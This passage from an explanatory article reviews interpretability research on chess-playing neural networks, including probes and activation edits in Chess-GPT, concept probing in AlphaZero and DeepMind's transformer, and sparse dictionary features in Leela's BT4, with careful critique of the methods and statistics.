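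Games that began with 20 random moves provide better evidence. The unedited network won only 16.7 percent of these, and adding the skill direction raised this to 43.2 percent. Karvonen argues that the network treats the random moves as weak play and so predicts more weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

### Rebuilding the board from the moves

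The probe results don't explain how the network computes the board position. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025), Mei proposes an algorithm for how a GPT-2-style transformer trained on game text does this.

In any such algorithm, a layer can use only what the layers below it computed at earlier tokens, a constraint that a comment on the forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) describes for Othello. Chess-GPT's 16-layer version represents the board most accurately at about layer 12. The next token can't use that board until layer 13, by which point it should have computed its own. The transformer therefore has to rebuild most of the board at every token, whereas a person following a game updates one mental board after each move.

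After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6, an attention head could identify the white bishop on c6 by finding the latest move that ended there. Determining that b5 is now empty is harder, because "Bxc6" doesn't include b5, so the network has to work out which bishop could have made the capture. Another common notation writes this move as "b5c6", which shows that b5 is empty, but the network can then identify the piece on c6 as a bishop only by tracing it back through "f1b5" to its starting square. Castling and *en passant* make the task harder in both notations, since each changes a square that doesn't appear in the text. These look-ups illustrate the task and are not Mei's algorithm.

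Network depth seems to matter less than one might expect. Probes recover the board most accurately at layer 6 of the 8-layer version, and the 16-layer version takes twice as many layers to compute a board that is only slightly more accurate.

### Removing a piece from the stored board

To test whether Chess-GPT uses the board that the probes find, Karvonen edited that board and watched what happened to the moves. The procedure first finds a piece that the network is about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. It then takes the "own pawn" column of the probe for c2, scales it to length 1 to get a direction p, and steers the network by subtracting αp from the residual stream. The game text stays the same. The edited network then generates five moves, and a program checks whether they are legal on a board without the pawn. For the 16-layer network, 5,000 such tests gave these results:

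| Network | Moves legal with the piece in place | Moves legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

In the last column, the edit raises legality from 40.5 to 92.0 percent. The unedited network scores above zero because some of its moves use other pieces.

The table is evidence that the direction stands for "there is a pawn on c2" rather than "move the c2 pawn". If it stood for the move, subtracting it might discourage that move, but it would not open c2 to the network's other pieces. Yet at least 6.6 percent of the edited network's moves (92.0 minus 85.4) are legal only if the piece is gone. The piece belongs to the side to move, so these must be moves onto or through its square, such as a queen going from d3 to c2. The unedited network makes illegal moves of any kind only 0.1 percent of the time. Some of these moves could still be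 accidental, since the edit also causes moves that are illegal with or without the piece. A useful control would count how often the edited network moves onto squares occupied by its *other* pieces.

When Karvonen removed the c2 pawn, the probes also detected the other white pawns less distinctly, as one would expect if the directions for different pawns overlap. The edit changes the score of a probe column w by −α(w · p). Suppose the pawn directions for c2 and d2 both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.2, and both pawns start with a score of 5. Subtracting 8 times the c2 direction lowers the c2 score to −3 and the d2 score to 3.4.

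The strength, α, therefore has to be tuned. According to *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen's blog post about the experiment, the network still makes illegal moves when α is too small and produces random characters when it is too large. Searching for the best α for each move raised legality to about 98 percent, but this is an upper bound because the search picked α by checking whether the resulting moves were legal.

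Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the idea with their own 12-layer network, trained on 94 million Lichess games. The games were written in the "b5c6" style of notation, with one token per square name. Their probes reached 95 percent accuracy in the middle layers, compared with 78 percent for a probe given only the token vectors from before the first layer. To edit the activations, they subtracted the probe's direction at a fixed strength, half the length of the normalised activation.

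Their measure of success is the total probability that the network gives to legal continuations,

L = Σ yᵥ, summed over all legal tokens v

where yᵥ is the probability of token v. Without an edit, L averaged 99.7 percent on the real board and 41.0 percent on the board with the piece removed. The second figure is low because about 60 percent of the probability typically goes to the network's favourite move, which needs the missing piece. With the edit, the average rose to 88.8 percent. This is often quoted as an 88 percent success rate, but it is an average probability and not the share of edits that worked.

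Two controls show that the direction of the intervention matters, not just its size. A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75 percent of the time, while the probe's direction left it unchanged 0.05 percent of the time. Adding the activation from six tokens later in the same game gave an L of only 62 percent on the later board. This second test was harsh because six tokens usually make three half-moves, which makes it the other player's turn, and because adding the later activation to the current one mixes two boards.

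Davis and colleagues also derived edits from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. These edits achieved about 41 percent, hardly better than no edit. Davis and colleagues attribute this mainly to the autoencoders' training, which rewards accurate reconstruction rather than features that match chess concepts. A simpler reason may be that only about 14 features were active at once on average. Most middlegames have more pieces than that on the board, so each piece could not have had its own active feature.

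### What legal moves reveal about the stored board

A network can predict a legal move even if it represents most of the board incorrectly. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) tests board tracking without a probe by giving a network the moves so far, followed by the square of the piece to move. Suppose that piece is a bishop on f1. If the network continues with g1, it has probably misidentified the piece. If it continues with g2, where a white pawn stands, it has probably failed to track the pawn. But a correct answer such as c4 depends only on the bishop, the squares along its path and the safety of the king, so the network could pass even if it had the wrong piece on a8.

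Edits that change what another piece can do are more informative. After 1.e4 d5, the network of Davis and colleagues gave a 75.8 percent probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They then edited the network's representation of Black's pawns, moving the d5 pawn back to d7 and the e7 pawn forward to e5. This left White's e4 pawn with no legal move, and the probability of moving it became negligible, although the edit had not touched the direction for that pawn. The network instead gave 76 percent to moving the pawn on d2. This is a single example, but it is hard to explain unless the network uses the positions of Black's pawns to predict White's moves.

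Davis and colleagues also compared activations for the same board reached through different move orders. These should be similar if the network stores the board and not just the move history. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.04 before the first layer to 0.70 after the last, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and unrelated pairs in this test averaged about 0. But the test used only boards that appeared at least ten times, and identical boards also tend to have the same likely next move. Since similarity was highest in the last layer, shared predictions may explain part of it.

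In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) reach a much more sceptical conclusion. They trained 24 chess networks and had programs play White against them, using only legal moves, to provoke illegal replies. One program chose the move that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the network relied on that reading, this attack should have worked well. After 60 random half-moves, it provoked an illegal reply in 25 percent of games against a network trained on 16 million human games. Random moves did so in 50 percent, and a program that looked directly for likely illegal replies did so in 86 percent.

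Even when the attack on the probe worked, errors in the probe's board seldom explained the illegal reply. For the same network in games with ordinary openings, the reply was also illegal on the board the probe read off in 81 percent of cases. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board found by the probe has no causal role in the next move.

This conflicts less with the editing results than it seems to, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. Karvonen edited single layers of the 8-layer Chess-GPT. After an edit at the fifth layer, 85.5 percent of moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5 percent after an edit at the last layer and 41.0 percent without any edit. So Chess-GPT also makes little use of the board in its last layer, though it clearly uses it in the middle layers. Balogh and Jelasity also used the same White and Black labels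 at both players' moves, and Karvonen, Wright and colleagues note that linear probes with such labels had failed in earlier work on chess models. Repeating the attack with middle-layer probes, trained separately for each side's moves, would show whether the disagreement is real. Still, the 81 percent figure shows that a network can represent the board correctly and make an illegal move.

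## Probes for strategic ideas and king safety

Labels for strategic ideas come from a rule, an engine's score or an expert's opinion. They have quirks that labels for the contents of a square don't, and a probe trained on them will learn those quirks too.

### What counts as an unsafe king

One of the positions suggested earlier for testing the king token shows how much the choice of position matters. White has a king on g1, a bishop on c2 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8 and a rook on e8. It is White's turn, and Black threatens mate with rook to e1.

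McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used several labels about the king in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, their study of DeepMind's self-taught chess engine. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, also judged AlphaZero's games by eye. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, included a rule called king danger among the 172 concepts they probed for in Maia-2.

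| Label | What decides it | White's king in this position |
|---|---|---|
| check | the side to move is in check | no |
| mate threat | the opponent could mate at once if it were their turn | yes |
| attacked squares | how many squares next to the king the enemy attacks | 0 of 5 |
| king danger | the enemy attacks at least five such squares | no |
| Stockfish 8's king safety | attackers near each king, pawn shelter and other terms, White's total minus Black's | middlegame score probably favours White, who has more pawn cover |
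| expert's verdict | judgement | safe after a pawn move such as h3 |

If White overlooks the threat and Black mates on e1, the check label changes to "yes", but king danger stays "no" because the rook attacks only one square beside the king, f1. A king in the corner can never reach the threshold of five attacked squares, since it has only three neighbouring squares. The label can also be "yes" when a king is not in danger. In a rook ending with White's king on e4, Black's king on e6 and Black's rook on d8, Black attacks five of the eight squares around White's king, although a central king is usually an asset in such endings.

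A probe's success on one of these labels is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes another. Check is also the label most closely tied to the king's next move, which was the problem with the first result in *The king token*. An experimenter could find out which kind of danger a probe has learned by testing it only on positions where the labels disagree.

### King safety and material in AlphaZero

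AlphaZero uses a convolutional network, not a transformer. The network has 20 blocks, and each block outputs 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 in total. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human concepts in it did not come from human games.

For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a sparse linear probe, which estimates the concept's value from the activations z as

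ĉ = w · z + b

Training minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, λ Σ|wᵢ|, which drives most of the weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts such as check, a further function turns the probe's weighted sum into a probability. McGrath and colleagues trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored them on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved throughout its million training steps, which let them track when and where each concept became readable.

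For numerical concepts the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value in a position and c̄ is the average over all test positions. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always outputs the average gets 0.

The probe for Stockfish's total evaluation reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers in versions of the network trained for at least 64,000 steps. The probes for king safety, threats and mobility improved sharply around 32,000 steps. The accuracy of the probe for mate threats kept rising through the network's full depth. Since this label depends on what the opponent could do next, McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead.

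A high r² for king safety needs careful interpretation because a few extreme positions can dominate it. Suppose six positions have scores of 1, −1, 1, −1, 10 and −10, and the last two involve a heavy attack on one of the kings. A probe that predicts those two scores exactly and outputs 0 for the others has an r² of 1 − 4/204, or 0.98. This probe detects heavy attacks but can't distinguish a slightly safer king from a slightly weaker one.

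McGrath and colleagues also examined how AlphaZero's own evaluation relates to six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance (which compares the two sides' mix of pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space. They fitted

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

where v̂ estimates the network's prediction of the game's outcome and c holds the six scores. Material had a clearly non-zero weight after only 2,000 training steps. King safety did not until after 8,000, and its weight grew substantially only from 32,000 onwards. In a separate fit that used only piece counts, the values of the pieces approached the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.

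This fit shows that AlphaZero's evaluation came to vary with Stockfish's king-safety score even after allowing for the other five. It doesn't use the network's activations, so it can't locate king safety within the network.

Kramnik's assessment supports the same conclusion. Before seeing the other results, he studied 100 games between the versions saved at 32,000 and 64,000 training steps. The later version won 79 and lost one, and he thought the main difference was its understanding of king safety in imbalanced positions. The earlier version seemed to underestimate its opponent's attacks and overestimate its own. But he also found the later version somewhat stronger in every respect, and a network that is better at tactics will judge attacks better even without a separate concept of king safety.

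Each side's piece count is easy to read at every layer, including the input. Stockfish's material score, which also includes terms that depend on the position, became harder to read from the later layers than from the early ones after about 100,000 training steps. The scores for threats and imbalance showed the same pattern. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

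"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" describes several limits of its probing method. A probe may detect something that is only correlated with the concept, and no value of r² marks the point at which a concept is definitely present. Low accuracy is also ambiguous for a concept such as "threats", because AlphaZero may detect the same threats as Stockfish but weigh them differently. The sparsity penalty can also make a probe miss information that the network encodes. If the network marks a capturable queen at the queen's own square, a sparse probe may keep only the weights for squares where queens are captured most often. Similarly, a king-safety probe could work well for kings on g1 and badly for kings that castled queenside.

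McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of those where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out such captures because its search deals with them, so the probe had apparently picked up something that AlphaZero's network computes and Stockfish's evaluation function does not.

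### How common the concept is

For yes-or-no concepts, accuracy depends heavily on the base rate, the share of positions where the concept is present. Suppose the side to move is in check in 5 percent of positions and faces a mate threat in a different 5 percent. A probe that always outputs "no" is then 95 percent accurate for mate threats, and a perfect detector of checks is 90 percent accurate for them, though neither finds any mate threats.

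McGrath and colleagues avoided this by using equal numbers of positions with and without each concept. They then rescaled accuracy to 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing scores 0. On a balanced set, the check detector would be right about mate threats only 47 percent of the time, because it would miss all of them and raise some false alarms.

Balanced tests can also make a probe look more reliable than it would be on ordinary positions. Suppose a probe is right in 90 percent of positions with a mate threat and in 90 percent of those without one. In 1,000 ordinary positions, 50 of which contain a threat, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. About two thirds of the positions it flagged would contain no threat, despite its balanced accuracy of 90 percent.

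Balancing also doesn't remove shortcuts. Suppose a set has equal numbers of middlegames and endgames, with a passed pawn in 20 percent of the middlegames and 80 percent of the endgames. Half the positions then have a passed pawn, but a probe can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting pieces and outputting "yes" only for endgames. On a balanced set of middlegames, the same probe outputs "no" every time and its accuracy falls to 50 percent.

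Both tests use the same network. The results differ because of distribution shift, meaning that the test positions differ systematically from the training positions. A probe trained on the raw board could count pieces just as well, so comparing the two probes would reveal the piece-counting shortcut.

### Six strategic concepts in DeepMind's transformer

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed DeepMind's 270-million-parameter model for strategic ideas. The labels came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions for testing chess engines. It has 15 themes with 100 positions each, according to jomega's Lichess post *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*.

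Lomasov and colleagues chose six of the suite's themes. Their introduction mentions king safety as an example of a precisely defined human concept, but the suite has no king safety theme. The nearest is "Activity of the King". The study therefore provides no evidence about whether the model encodes king safety.

To test whether probes could still detect the concepts in unfamiliar positions, the researchers also collected 240 positions from games of Chess960, a variant where the back-rank pieces start in random order. Experts rated above 2200 labelled the positions, 40 for each concept.

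The study used three types of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer model. The first was the concept vector, which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. It is a direction v with few non-zero entries, chosen so that v · r⁺ is at least as large as v · r⁻ for as many pairs as possible, where r⁺ is the activation for a position with the concept and r⁻ is the activation for one without it. The second was a logistic regression, and the third was a small neural network that received the activations of all 79 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the first two probes, which are linear, when Lomasov and colleagues trained them on standard chess.

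| Concept | Concept vector, standard chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| advancing the f, g or h pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| advancing the a, b or c pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
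| open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |

The concept vectors look better than the logistic probes, but the two scores may not be comparable. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Schut and colleagues, reports how often a test position with the concept scores higher than one without it. If Lomasov and colleagues did the same, their concept vectors had an easier task than the probes, because ranking two positions requires no fixed cut-off. Suppose the scores are 10, 8, 6 and 4 for four positions with the concept, and 7, 5, 3 and 1 for four without it. The position with the concept scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, or 81 percent, but the best cut-off classifies only 75 percent of the positions correctly.

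Accuracy was highest in layers 2 and 5 and typically fell to 50 to 65 percent by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess as humans do, while the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, drift toward "alien" representations. They attribute the drop on Chess960 to the model's reliance on memorised patterns.

### Labels that describe a move

The suite's themes describe what a player should do in a position, which may differ from what is already on the board. The positions test whether an engine finds the right move. One example on rebel13.nl awards 10 points for a rook capture on b4, 9 for another rook capture, and 7 and 2 for two knight moves. In *STS (v12.0)*, Swaminathan (2010) describes the plan for centre control as posting a piece in the centre and adds "No pawn moves". A position where White already controls the centre but should now push a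 pawn on the a-file would belong to a different theme.

The model's input includes both a position and a move. To extract activations, Lomasov and colleagues paired each position with the move the model preferred, and both linear probes used only the activation of that move's token. If the move takes a knight to d5, a probe has much of what it needs to identify a "knight outpost", even without any information about pawns. A probe may also recognise advances of the a, b or c pawn from the move alone, since most moves of one square up those files are pawn moves.

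The accuracies fit this explanation. All three types of probe are most accurate on the three pawn themes and knight outposts, where the right move usually has a distinctive shape. They are least accurate on centre control and open files, where any of several pieces may make the right move. Six concepts are too few to settle the matter, but it would help to run a control that keeps the board fixed and replaces the preferred move with another legal one. If the probe's output then changes from "outpost" to "no outpost", it was responding to the move.

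The labels are noisy too. When jomega gave Stockfish 14 three seconds per position, its move differed from the listed best move in 220 of the 1,500 positions. The outpost set in *STS (v3.0)* (Swaminathan and Corbit, 2009) is titled "Knight Outposts/Centralization/Repositioning", so some of its positions may contain no outpost.

Lomasov and colleagues don't report the usual baselines, such as an untrained network, shuffled labels or a probe on the raw input. The most useful addition would be a probe that receives only the move. They also don't specify where the positions without a given concept came from. If these were the 500 positions from the other five themes, a probe that always output "no" would be 83 percent accurate, close to the best results in the table. The probes trained on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, and the accuracies near 50 percent in deep layers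 suggest that the test set was balanced too, but they don't state this.

### Why accuracy falls in the deep layers

The decline appears for all six concepts and all three probes, so it is probably real. It may result from how the model uses the last token. The DeepMind model scores one proposed move at a time, from that token's final activation. In early layers, the token has to represent which move is proposed. By the final layer, it only has to represent an evaluation, so a pawn push and a knight move with the same winning chances can look alike. A concept could therefore fade from this token while the network still uses ordinary chess ideas elsewhere.

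AlphaZero is a useful comparison because its late layers do have to choose a move. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* found that concept vectors for themes from the same test suite satisfied their constraints on 90 to 92 percent of the test data in four of AlphaZero's last layers. This is the opposite of what Lomasov and colleagues found, and would be expected if the labels mostly describe the best move. The comparison is loose, since AlphaZero has a different architecture and the vectors could draw on activations for the whole board. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that strong networks lose human concepts in their last layers.

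Another possibility is that the information changes format. For example, a layer might mark an outpost by giving two of its numbers the same sign, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean "present" while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean "absent". No weighted sum can separate the two groups, even though the two numbers fully determine whether an outpost is present. The black-and-white labels for Othello-GPT caused a similar problem for linear probes. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their linear method may miss concepts encoded this way.

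The neural-network probe in the study by Lomasov and colleagues was non-linear, so it might seem to rule this out. Its formula is

S = σ(v₂ · ReLU(Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂)

where R holds the activations of all tokens, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and σ converts the result into a probability. If v₁ puts all its weight on the move token and b₁ is large enough to keep every number positive, this becomes the logistic probe. The neural probe could therefore have matched the logistic one, yet it was between 11 and 17 points less accurate on standard chess. The shortfall must come from its training or its sparsity penalty, and its low accuracy at layer 15 is no better guide to what the layer contains.

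The training sets were also small. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe learned from about 80 examples of a concept, and even the logistic probe had 1,024 weights to fit. McGrath and colleagues used at least 50,000 positions for every yes-or-no concept. With only about 80 examples, a probe may miss a concept that accounts for a small part of the activation, and this could happen more often in layers where other information accounts for more of the activation.

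### What the drop on Chess960 can mean

In Lomasov and colleagues' results, accuracy is 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess across the 18 combinations of concept and probe, with an average drop of 7.6. They describe the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but only four of the differences exceed 10 points. Because accuracy falls in all 18 combinations, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the individual results are uncertain. If the test for knight outposts used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 72 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

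The drop also reflects several changes at once. The positions are unfamiliar to the model, the activations differ from those the probe was trained on, and different people supplied the labels. A probe that learned "knight outpost, centralisation or repositioning" from the test suite would lose accuracy on positions that experts labelled strictly for outposts, even if the model handled both sets equally well.

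Training and testing on Chess960 alone should remove the mismatch between the two sets. For knight outposts, the concept vector scored 72.5 percent, almost the same as before, while logistic regression fell to 58.9 percent. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the model to parse. But these probes had only about 32 training examples of each concept, fewer than half as many as in standard chess. Repeating the standard-chess experiment with the set cut to 40 positions per concept would show how much of the gap comes from having less training data.

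Other evidence makes pure memorisation unlikely. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained another chess transformer of the same size and tested it on situations very different from its training data. It consistently chose valid moves and found good moves in unusual puzzles. But following the rules in strange positions requires less than recognising an outpost, so a network could pass these tests and still recognise strategic ideas inconsistently.

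Automatic labeling could settle much of this for outposts. An outpost is defined only by the positions of the knight and the pawns, so a program could label hundreds of thousands of positions from both kinds of chess by the same rule. The experimenter could then match the two sets for the number of pieces and the type of move, and probe the token of the knight's square as well as the move token. If accuracy still fell with depth on both tokens, even with a well-trained non-linear probe, there would be much stronger evidence that the deep layers stop encoding the concept.

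## Sparse features that fire on particular squares

A probe can find only concepts that an experimenter has labelled in advance. Dictionary learning instead breaks a network's activations down into recurring patterns, called features, which people then try to interpret. In Leela's BT4 network and in Maia-3, every token is a square, so a feature is active on particular squares, and those squares are often the best clue to its meaning.

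### More concepts than numbers

The numbers in a layer are hard to interpret one at a time because they are seldom zero and one number often responds to several unrelated things. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes this about language models, and much the same was true of the numbers in the hobby transformer's king token.

The usual explanation is superposition: the network fits in more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction instead of a number of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as

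x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ

where x is the activation, the fⱼ are the directions of the concepts, and the aⱼ are their strengths, most of which are zero in any one case.

Vectors of two numbers can have only two perpendicular directions, but three concepts can share them if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the first direction stands for "pinned", and only that concept is present, with a strength of 3. The dot products of the activation with the three directions are then 3, −1.5 and −1.5, and ignoring the negative values gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are both present with a strength of 3, the dot products are 1.5, 1.5 and −3, so each concept appears at half its strength. If all three are equally present, they cancel out and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once. That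 suits tactical motifs, since most squares in most positions aren't involved in a pin or a mate threat.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. In the top-K version it computes

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

The first line gives every feature in the dictionary a score, keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds the results to a constant. With K = 2 and scores of 0.3, 4, 1.1 and 2.5, only the second and fourth features stay active, and x̂ is 4 times the second direction plus 2.5 times the fourth, plus the constant. Training adjusts the weights to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Other versions penalize every active feature instead of fixing K.

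A transcoder uses the same two formulas, but x is the input of a feed-forward network and the second formula has to match that network's output. It therefore approximates what the layer computes, rather than describing what an activation contains as an autoencoder does. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes each feature by two vectors. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the output.

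Board games were an early test of such dictionaries. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* picked the chess-model feature that best matched each piece on each square and averaged these features' F1 scores. The best autoencoder reached 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.11 for an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights.

The training objective doesn't refer to chess or to meaning, so a dictionary can reproduce activations well and still contain the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth, the top-K version, recovered 43 percent. The recovered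 directions were almost all among the most common. If chess networks are similar, their dictionaries should find "enemy pawn" easily and miss many rarer tactical ideas.

### Tracing a feature back to its source

A transcoder handles one square at a time, so it can't show how attention carries information about a bishop on d3 to h7. Attention heads are hard to interpret for reasons similar to those for single numbers in the model's activations, since a head may do several unrelated jobs or share one job with other heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this attention superposition in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their remedy, Lorsa, trains thousands of very narrow attention heads to reproduce the output of a layer's few original heads. In one of the language models they studied, about a quarter of the narrow heads did work that several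 original heads had shared.

An ordinary head moves a vector from one token to another, but each Lorsa head moves a single number. Its activation on square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from square i to square j and w is a learned vector that reads one number from each square. Only the K most active heads on each square contribute to the output. A Lorsa head therefore behaves like a transcoder feature, with one activation per square and one output direction, and Lin and colleagues simply call it a Lorsa feature in their study of BT4.

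The activation is a sum over squares, and each term is one square's contribution. He et al. call these terms the *z pattern*. Suppose a feature on h7 gives d3 an attention weight of 0.7 and h3 a weight of 0.2, and reads the value 6 from d3, 1 from h3 and 0 from everywhere else. Its activation is 4.2 + 0.2 = 4.4, and 95 percent of it comes from d3.

The z pattern doesn't explain why the attention weight for d3 was high. In BT4 that weight depends on the contents of both squares and on *smolgen*, which adjusts attention using the whole board. A black pawn on e4 blocks the bishop's diagonal and could weaken the feature on h7 by lowering the weight for d3, but the pawn wouldn't appear in the z pattern. He and colleagues also acknowledge doubts about interpreting each Lorsa head on its own, because groups of heads in their dictionaries share the weights that determine where to attend.

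### Half a million features in BT4

Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder and a Lorsa for each of BT4's 15 layers on 800 million square tokens, or 12.5 million positions, from rated human games on Lichess. They set aside another 100 million tokens for analysis. Each dictionary has 16,384 features, 16 times as many as the 1,024 numbers in BT4's vectors, and K is 30. Together the dictionaries have 491,520 features. Each position produces 57,600 activations, counting a feature once for every square where it is active.

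The dictionaries only approximate BT4's computation. In every layer, their error is less than 30 percent of the size of the original output, and they explain more than 60 percent of its variance. The Lorsas do worst in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues run their interventions on the original BT4, so whatever the dictionaries miss still influences its moves, but no feature accounts for it. BT4 also learned from engine games, so a dictionary trained on positions from human games may lack features for the kinds of position that only engines reach.

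Three players, rated roughly 1000, 2000 and 2100, scored from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature in their samples responded to the same thing and how complex that thing was.

| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The raters saw the Lorsa features without their z patterns, so that all three kinds of feature looked alike. This probably lowered the Lorsa score, since a feature that marks "squares my bishop can reach" is harder to recognise without the z pattern that links it to the bishop.

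Features score much better than neurons, but neurons are an easy baseline. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a language model while keeping the feature directions close to their random starting values. When a second language model judged how well short descriptions predicted each feature's activity, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 and normal ones 0.90. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, often got similar scores even when the language model had random weights. Neither group tested transcoders.

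Results from chess are more encouraging, because the autoencoder for the random-weight chess model scored so badly. But BT4's input, unlike that model's, includes the piece locations, so a random-weight BT4 might still yield a perfect feature for enemy knights. Rating features from that network alongside the real ones would show how much of the 4.15 rating depends on what BT4 has learned.

### Checking features against rules

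For some features, Lin and colleagues went beyond ratings and wrote rules that a program can check. They counted a feature as active on a square when its activation exceeded 10 percent of its maximum. Precision is the share of active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares where the feature is active. The table gives a selection, with layers numbered from 0 to 14.

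| What the feature marks | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| enemy knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| own pawn | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| square that the own knight can reach | 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| square that the own bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| enemy piece that an own pawn can take | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| queen exchange | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| check that costs a rook or queen | 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |
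| mate threat by the enemy queen | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| mating square for the own queen or rook | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |

The perfect features are the least surprising, because each square's input already has an entry for "enemy knight" and the first layer only has to pass it on. The movement features are more interesting because their z patterns link the marked square to the piece that can reach it, although information about piece moves in the input may help BT4's attention here. The tactical features are much less exact.

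Suppose the enemy queen threatens mate in 100 of 1,000 positions, on one square each. A recall of 10 percent means the feature is active in 10 of those 100. These 10 are 67 percent of its activations, so it is active about 15 times in total.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Mate threat | 10 | 90 |
| No mate threat | 5 | 895 |

The probability of a mate threat is 10 percent overall, 67 percent when the feature is active, and 9 percent when it is inactive. So the feature is related to mate threats, but BT4 can't be relying on it alone to detect them.

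Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to *feature splitting*, in which a dictionary divides one human concept among several narrower features. One feature might cover mates on the back rank and another mates beside a castled king. Ten such features could catch all 100 threats even if each caught only ten. A program could test this by adding related features one at a time and checking whether recall rises while precision holds. Without such a test, low recall could equally mean that the feature represents something else that overlaps with mate threats.

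Splitting doesn't explain the false alarms, because a feature for a narrower kind of mate threat would still fire only on mate threats. Lin and colleagues suggest that their cut-off is so low that weak, noisy activations count as errors. If so, raising it from 10 to, say, 50 percent of the maximum should increase precision. Or the feature may detect something simpler, such as a square next to the king that the enemy queen can reach with support from another piece. A feature in the network's second layer is more likely to detect that than to detect whether the king has an escape.

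The rules can also differ from the labels. The label for the last feature in the table refers to checkmate, but its rule counts any square where the queen or rook could give check. Since nearly every mating square is also a checking square, the feature's precision for actual mates can hardly be higher than 64.5 percent and may be much lower.

Lin and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for 21 features, which they don't present as a random sample. The results show that some of BT4's features have a checkable chess meaning, but they don't show how common such features are among the other 491,499. The researchers could not interpret some features at all, including "dense" ones that are active in a large share of positions. Language models also failed to label features reliably, even when given the board and the active squares.

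### The mate that BT4 missed

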